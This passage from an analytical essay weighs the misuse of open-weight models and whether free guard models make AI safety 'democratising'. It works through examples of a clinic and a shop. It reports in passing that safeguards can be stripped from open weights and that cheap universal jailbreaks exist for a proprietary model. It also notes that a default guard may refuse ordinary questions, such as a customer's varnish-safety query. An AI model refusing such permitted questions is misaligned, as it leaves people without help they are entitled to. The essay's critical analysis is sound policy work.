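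Hosts can also move to countries with permissive laws, and Hadley's worst case is a stripped frontier model that runs as a public service from such a country. Public sites that distribute weights are another place to intervene, but Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

It is also unclear who would be responsible when a modified model causes harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats a company that significantly changes a model as its new provider. This rule might apply to a business that removes a model's safeguards and sells access to it, but it would do little about an anonymous person who uploads the modified model.

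Duties on hosts would therefore help most with the largest models, and for a limited time. If a model that fits on one graphics card in 2028 can do what Kimi K3.1 Pro does now, a downloader will not need a host. The effects of filtering stay with the weights wherever they run, but filtering works less well against hacking. A developer worried about both biological misuse and hacking would have reason to support filtering as well as duties on hosts.

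### Attackers can use proprietary models too

One objection is that this effort is misplaced while proprietary models are so easy to misuse. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $58. An attacker with such a jailbreak doesn't need graphics cards, stripped weights or a careless host. Hadley concludes that whether a model is open or closed is "not the fault line" in his results. Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, although his results include only four closed models, too few for a firm comparison.

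The objection is partly right. An attacker will use whichever route is easiest, so restricting open-weight models would achieve little if Grok offered the same help for $58. Every badly protected proprietary model weakens the case for withholding open weights of similar ability, because releasing them adds less marginal risk.

The Next Web gives the usual reply, that a company can fix a proprietary model but nobody can recall open weights. But FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so blocking one would hardly help, and the company would have to improve the whole layer. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this is possible, and the improvement would apply to all the company's users at once. If one host of an open-weight model improves its guard, people who already have the weights are unaffected.

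Jailbreaks are also an imperfect substitute for a stripped model. In CAISI's tests, public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Jailbreaking a proprietary service leaves a record with a company that can close the account and help the police, while the owner of a stripped model can make thousands of attempts in private.

Weak safeguards on proprietary models are a good reason to demand better ones from companies like xAI, and a reason not to treat open-weight models as the only source of danger. But they don't make releasing a more capable open-weight model harmless. If xAI fixes Grok next year, the current jailbreaks will stop working, but any weights released in the meantime will still be available.

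## Whether these safety gains are democratising

A free safety layer can make protected AI cheaper and let the organisation that runs it set the rules. This is democratising in the loose sense that more organisations get access, but it gives ordinary people little say, because whoever runs the model controls the layer. A clinic's patients can influence its guard model only if the clinic lets them, and the victims of a misused model usually have no influence at all.

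### Four meanings of the word

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that people in the AI industry mean by "democratisation". The most familiar is wider use, as when people in the early 2010s spoke of the democratisation of 3D printers because the public could buy and operate them much more easily. The second is wider participation in development, where more people can help design, adapt and test AI. The third is wider sharing of AI companies' profits, for instance through taxes or a "windfall clause", a binding promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. The fourth is a wider say in governance, which gives the people AI affects more influence over who may build, release and use it.

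These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it directly, and someone could use it to find new toxins. The public might prefer to restrict the tool to licensed users and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. That decision would respect democratic governance but limit who can use the tool.

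A free safety layer mainly democratises use, because it lowers the cost of running a protected system. It can also widen participation in development, since anyone can study an open-weight guard, train it further in their own language and publish the result. But someone still has to organise that work. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, an open model that works in 46 languages, with Hugging Face coordinating them and the French government providing funds.

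The layer does almost nothing to share profits, though it may lower a charity's bills. It can help with governance only indirectly, by putting the rules in a form that people outside AI companies can write and change.

### The argument in four premises

The case for calling a free safety layer democratising can be set out like this:

1. Safe deployment of AI has depended on a few providers.
2. A free safety layer lets other deployers reach comparable safety.
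3. More people therefore get safe AI.
4. Spreading safe AI in this way is democratisation.

Much of the support for the premise about dependence comes from organisations that make or distribute free tools. One is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in February 2025. In ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, Hugging Face explains that small developers often lack the resources to build safety tools, struggle to adapt ready-made ones, and are sometimes refused access altogether. ROOST's June 2026 announcement, *Coop 1.0*, describes child-safety tools as long locked inside the largest platforms. OpenAI's safety work illustrates the difficulty for small deployers, since in some launches the company devoted as much as 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning.

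One objection is that the components of safety scaffolding were already free. For the November 2024 Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which led to *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François and colleagues listed 20 filters that developers could use with open models, including several from Meta and Google. Small organisations could also buy access to a protected proprietary model, so they had safeguards available even if they depended on a few providers.

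The reply is that dependence matters even when the service is cheap, because the provider decides what counts as dangerous and can change that decision without notice. The free components were also unfinished. Thirteen of the 20 filters worked only in English, and François and colleagues found that tools often duplicated one another or did not work together. Free software also does not supply staff time, the largest cost of the charity's safety layer. The premise therefore seems broadly right about complete protected systems but wrong about their components.

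### Comparable safety, but for what?

The evidence that safety scaffolding can make open-weight models about as safe as frontier models covers only specialised systems with mostly honest users, and harms that fixed rules can prevent.

A defender can reply that most small deployers need only specialised systems. François and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a system's safety without knowing its intended use, because a school and a hospital should accept different kinds and levels of harm. A clinic whose assistant answers questions about appointments and medicines does not need to resist a chemical-weapons jailbreak as well as Claude does.

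That is a good reply, but it narrows the conclusion. The layer then gives deployers comparable safety only for limited purposes, and each deployer has to check that its own purpose is one of them.

### More people with safe AI

ROOST reports that Osprey, its free software for investigating abuse on online platforms, processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky. Osprey is not a guard for language models, but its use shows that organisations will adopt a shared safety tool on a large scale.

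Whether wider adoption makes people safer depends on what the new adopters did before. Suppose 1,000 organisations adopt the same guarded open-weight model, and each handles 10,000 requests a month. Per 10,000 requests, the guarded model gives 15 harmful answers, the bare model 60 and a frontier service 5. If 300 of the organisations previously ran the bare model, 300 used the frontier service and 400 used no AI, the monthly change in harmful answers is

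300 × (15 − 60) + 300 × (15 − 5) + 400 × 15 = −4,500.

If only 100 previously ran the bare model and 600 used no AI, the total number of harmful answers rises by 7,500. The guard cuts the bare model's harmful answers by three quarters in both cases, but the total rises in the second because so many organisations are new to AI.

A rise is not necessarily bad. The 600 newcomers also receive almost six million harmless answers a month, many of which may be valuable. But the claim that "more people get safe AI" describes only the benefit, and anyone who makes it should also be able to say how many of those people are switching from something less safe.

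Access for organisations is also different from access for the people they serve. When a charity installs a guarded model, its clients get a service they did not choose and may not know is AI. They can still benefit, as patients benefit from a scanner they do not operate. But Seger and colleagues' drug example shows that people can share in a technology's benefits without wide access to the technology itself. Someone who wants more patients to have safe AI could instead subsidise a frontier service for clinics.

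### Is spreading it democratisation?

In everyday English, "democratise" often just means "make widely available". Khan (2025) uses it this way in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* to describe ROOST's aims, and also notes that each platform still makes its own governance and policy decisions. This usage is fine as long as nobody takes it to mean more.

A more ambitious defence is that open weights and free guards are democratic because they prevent a handful of companies from deciding for everyone. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, used similar reasoning to justify releasing the company's image models, warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology.

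Seger and colleagues reply that Mostaque explained why control should be dispersed, but not who should decide to disperse it. His own company made that decision. They argue that access gets its democratic value from the wishes of the people it affects, so governance takes precedence over the other three meanings of "democratisation". Calling a release "democratising" assumes that a democratic process would have chosen it. They conclude that "AI democratisation" is a mostly unfortunate term and suggest "broad accessibility" for anyone who means only availability.

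One could answer that the public has no vote on proprietary models either. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what Claude and GPT refuse, and their customers can only accept this or leave. If neither kind of release is democratic, with an open-weight model a parliament, a health service or a town can at least adopt its own rules later.

The problem with this answer is that a later vote can change or close a proprietary service but cannot recall released weights. Seger and colleagues mention Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company offered only to approved researchers. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, and after that no public decision could restore the restriction.

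This objection applies much more to the model than to the safety layer. Publishing a guard carries some risk because attackers can practise against their own copy, but few people would want guards kept private for that reason. The layer becomes controversial when someone uses it to justify releasing a more capable model. The benefits then depend on people keeping the layer on, and most of the added misuse comes from people who don't.

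Openness has some political backing. Özcan and colleagues report that the declaration from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris endorsed developing open-source AI for the public, and that it had 64 signatories, though not the United States or the United Kingdom. The declaration did not distinguish the most advanced models from the rest, so it is weak evidence of whether the public would choose to release a model that can write exploits.

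### Who writes the rules?

Guards that read a written policy are the best case for calling these safety gains democratising, because the deployer decides what to flag instead of the guard's maker. OpenAI lets developers write their own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard or take one from elsewhere, and decide "how, if at all" to use its verdicts. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, which no AI company would think to include in a general list of harms.

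The Columbia Convening's participants wanted to extend control over safety to the communities that a system serves. The hosts, Mozilla and Columbia University, had coordinated a 2023 open letter with more than 1,800 signatories that called openness "an antidote not a poison". François and colleagues argue that no single model can suit every community's values. They also argue that outsiders notice failures that developers miss and offset the developers' conflicts of interest. They suggest, among other things, that a community describe its values and cultural context in ordinary language, which the deployer then puts directly into the system prompt. They see a drawback in training a separate model of the community's preferences, because this puts an intermediary between the community and the system.

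A written policy is well suited to this because twenty patients can debate two pages of rules over a weekend, but could hardly debate 14,000 labelled examples. Seger and colleagues describe a suitable method, in which organisers select a panel by lot so that it resembles the affected population, and the panel hears from experts before deciding. They consider this more legitimate than asking for volunteers, who mostly represent themselves. A health ministry could convene such a panel and offer the resulting policy to every clinic in the country.

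François and colleagues warn that participation can turn into unpaid labour for AI developers. They also cite research in which payment sometimes made people less willing to donate blood, so paying participants may not be a simple solution.

The guard's maker would also keep some influence through any terms the policy leaves undefined. OpenAI trained its internal Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching expert judgements, and built gpt-oss-safeguard using the same approach, so those experts' judgements will probably partly shape how the guard applies "serious distress".

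Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) welcomes gpt-oss-safeguard but identifies a more basic limit, which is that OpenAI released the tool without the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. A deployer can therefore inspect how the guard reasons but cannot see or build on OpenAI's own rules about what to allow. To involve more people, Hugging Face calls for measures including public registries of safeguards, benchmarks that researchers develop with communities, testing by non-experts, and governance that companies do not control alone. Hugging Face is a ROOST partner and benefits when people share open models, but its list is a fairly frank account of what is still missing.

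### How far ROOST is community-governed

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST)* describes ROOST's aim as putting safety "back in the hands of the people". The people who can use its tools directly are mostly developers and safety staff. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord founded ROOST, and Camille François's *Launching ROOST* puts its initial funding at $28 million. François is ROOST's president and the first-named author of the Columbia proceedings, so *Launching ROOST* and the proceedings are not independent sources.

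In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, François describes a plan for safety infrastructure controlled by "the trust and safety communities who rely on it". She names seven directors, including Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, Mozilla's president and a Google executive. The announcement describes no way for the public to elect or remove them. A separate committee of technical leaders guides the design of the tools. This group is broader than any one company would assemble and may well make good decisions, but it represents a profession and its supporters, and a platform's users often disagree with its moderators.

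ROOST has a better answer to the complaint that a few companies train all the guard models, because its model community now includes guards from Mistral, Roblox and the smaller companies Musubi and Zentropi. Having more guards makes it harder for any one maker to impose its view of harm. Musubi's PolicyLM also takes a written policy as input, and with only 1.7 billion parameters it should be affordable for small deployers.

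Many deployers will probably still keep a guard's default settings, which vary between guards. According to François and colleagues' list, Google's ShieldGemma covers sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 adds defamation, elections and "specialized advice", while another guard, Beaver-Dam, has a category for controversial topics and politics. A technician's choice of guard could therefore determine whether a school's assistant may discuss an election.

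### People who bear the risk

Deployers choose a system's rules, but the system also affects other people. François and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists of AI harms probably overrepresent developers' perspectives, and that safety discussions focus too heavily on direct users. They compare this with car safety, where a standard can protect the driver while neglecting pedestrians. A larger car, for example, may be safer for its buyer but increase the danger to everyone else on the road.

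Guards can have the same problem. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, a widely used filter for toxic comments, rated comments as more toxic when they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive training examples. A forum's owner might have been satisfied with the filter overall, but the people whose ordinary comments it flagged had no part in choosing it.

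With misuse, the people who benefit and the people who are harmed overlap even less. Suppose that releasing a model saves a million people $10 each and enables fraud that costs 1,000 other people $5,000 each. The total benefit is $10 million and the total loss is $5 million, so the totals favour release. But the victims may never have used the model, and each loses 500 times what a typical user gains. Seger and colleagues note that fraud using cloned voices may harm some groups more than others. A democratic process could still approve the release, perhaps with compensation for the victims, but the developer's decision to publish the weights does not replace that process.

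Gomes wants countries with little computing power to keep access to open-weight models, but accepts that the models' equalising potential is inseparable from their security risks. He proposes an international institution for AI with a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear technology. Unlike a guard model, it would give governments a say in release and oversight, though the people at risk would still depend on their governments to represent them well.

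### A clinic that writes its own policy

Suppose a small-town clinic runs an open-weight model on its own computers to answer patients' messages. Llama Guard's "specialized advice" category could block many of the questions the clinic wants the model to answer. The clinic therefore uses a guard that reads a written policy. The policy allows standard information about medicines, forbids diagnosis, and sends to a nurse any message that suggests a risk of suicide.

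The clinic can now offer a service it otherwise could not, and it has adapted that service to local needs. It has therefore gained in use and, to a modest extent, in development. It has also gained control, because no outside company can suddenly change the rules.

Whether the patients have gained any control depends on who wrote the policy. Suppose they send 5,000 messages a month, of which 20 show a real risk of suicide. A strict setting catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, while a looser one catches 80% and wrongly flags 2%.

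| Setting | Patients at risk whom the guard flags | Patients at risk whom it misses | Other messages sent to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 19 | 1 | 498 |
| Looser | 16 | 4 | about 100 |

The strict setting reaches three more patients at risk, but the nurse also reads about 400 more private messages from people who are not at risk. Medical training does not settle how to weigh those three patients against everyone else's privacy and the nurse's time. If the clinic manager picks the setting alone, the decision has moved from an AI company to that manager. This local control may be an improvement, since the manager knows the patients and they can complain in person, but it is not democratic.

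"Democratising" would fit better if patients had a binding vote on the setting, or if the clinic followed rules from an elected health authority. Seger and colleagues count existing laws and regulators as means of democratic governance, so the clinic would not need to hold a referendum. It could publish its policy, let patients appeal against the guard's decisions, and let patients' representatives change the policy. The open layer makes all this technically easy but does not require the clinic to do it.

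### A company that changes nothing

If an online furniture shop adds Llama Guard 3 to its customer-service assistant and keeps all the default settings, it gains the use of a free filter, and its customers see fewer harmful answers.

The shop has not helped develop anything, though, and Meta still decides what counts as harmful. A customer who asks whether a varnish is safe for someone with asthma might get a refusal because the guard treats the question as a request for specialised advice. François and colleagues list Llama Guard 3 as customisable, but *TRACE* found that no version supports a deployer's own categories.

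One argument for calling these gains democratising is that the shop has freedoms it has not used. It can inspect the guard, retrain it or replace it with one of the others, and Meta cannot withdraw the copy the shop has already downloaded. These options are valuable, and customers of a proprietary service have fewer of them. But they only let the shop leave and give it no say in Meta's decisions. The threat of leaving also puts less pressure on Meta than on a company that charges for its guard, because Meta loses no fee when a shop stops using a free one.

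If thousands of companies use the same guard, one vendor's rules will apply to all of them, and an attack that gets past the guard at one company will probably work at the others. Hugging Face warns that when a handful of organisations design the rules, everyone inherits their blind spots. Free distribution could make this worse if most deployers settle on the same guard.

### Plainer descriptions

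Several plainer phrases describe the same gains, and they differ in how much a speaker has to prove.

| Description | What the speaker has to show | Does it fit the clinic? | Does it fit the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad accessibility | More organisations can obtain and run the tools | Yes | Yes |
| Cheaper protected deployment | The system has a safety layer and costs less than a frontier service, including staff time | If it has enough traffic | If it has enough traffic |
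| Cheaper safe deployment | The system also meets a stated safety standard | Only after testing | Only after testing |
| Local control of safety rules | The deployer can set the rules and does so | Yes | No |
| Community-governed safety | The people whom the system serves can change the rules | Only if patients have a binding say | No |
| Democratised governance | Everyone whom the decision significantly affects has a fair say, directly or through representatives | Only in part, even with a patients' vote | No |

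The phrase "cheaper safe deployment" avoids a political claim but still requires evidence of safety. The clinic would have to show how often its guard misses patients at risk and how often harmful answers get through. "Cheaper protected deployment" requires only that a protective layer exists and that the total cost is lower, which a deployer can check from its own accounts.

Seger and colleagues' term "broad accessibility" fits both organisations, but it doesn't capture that the clinic can decide what its assistant may tell a patient, while the shop has left that decision to Meta. "Local control of safety rules" describes the clinic's additional gain without implying that patients had a vote. Even a patient vote would cover only the clinic's own system. The decision to publish the model's weights affects people far beyond the clinic, and its patients had no more say in it than anyone else.
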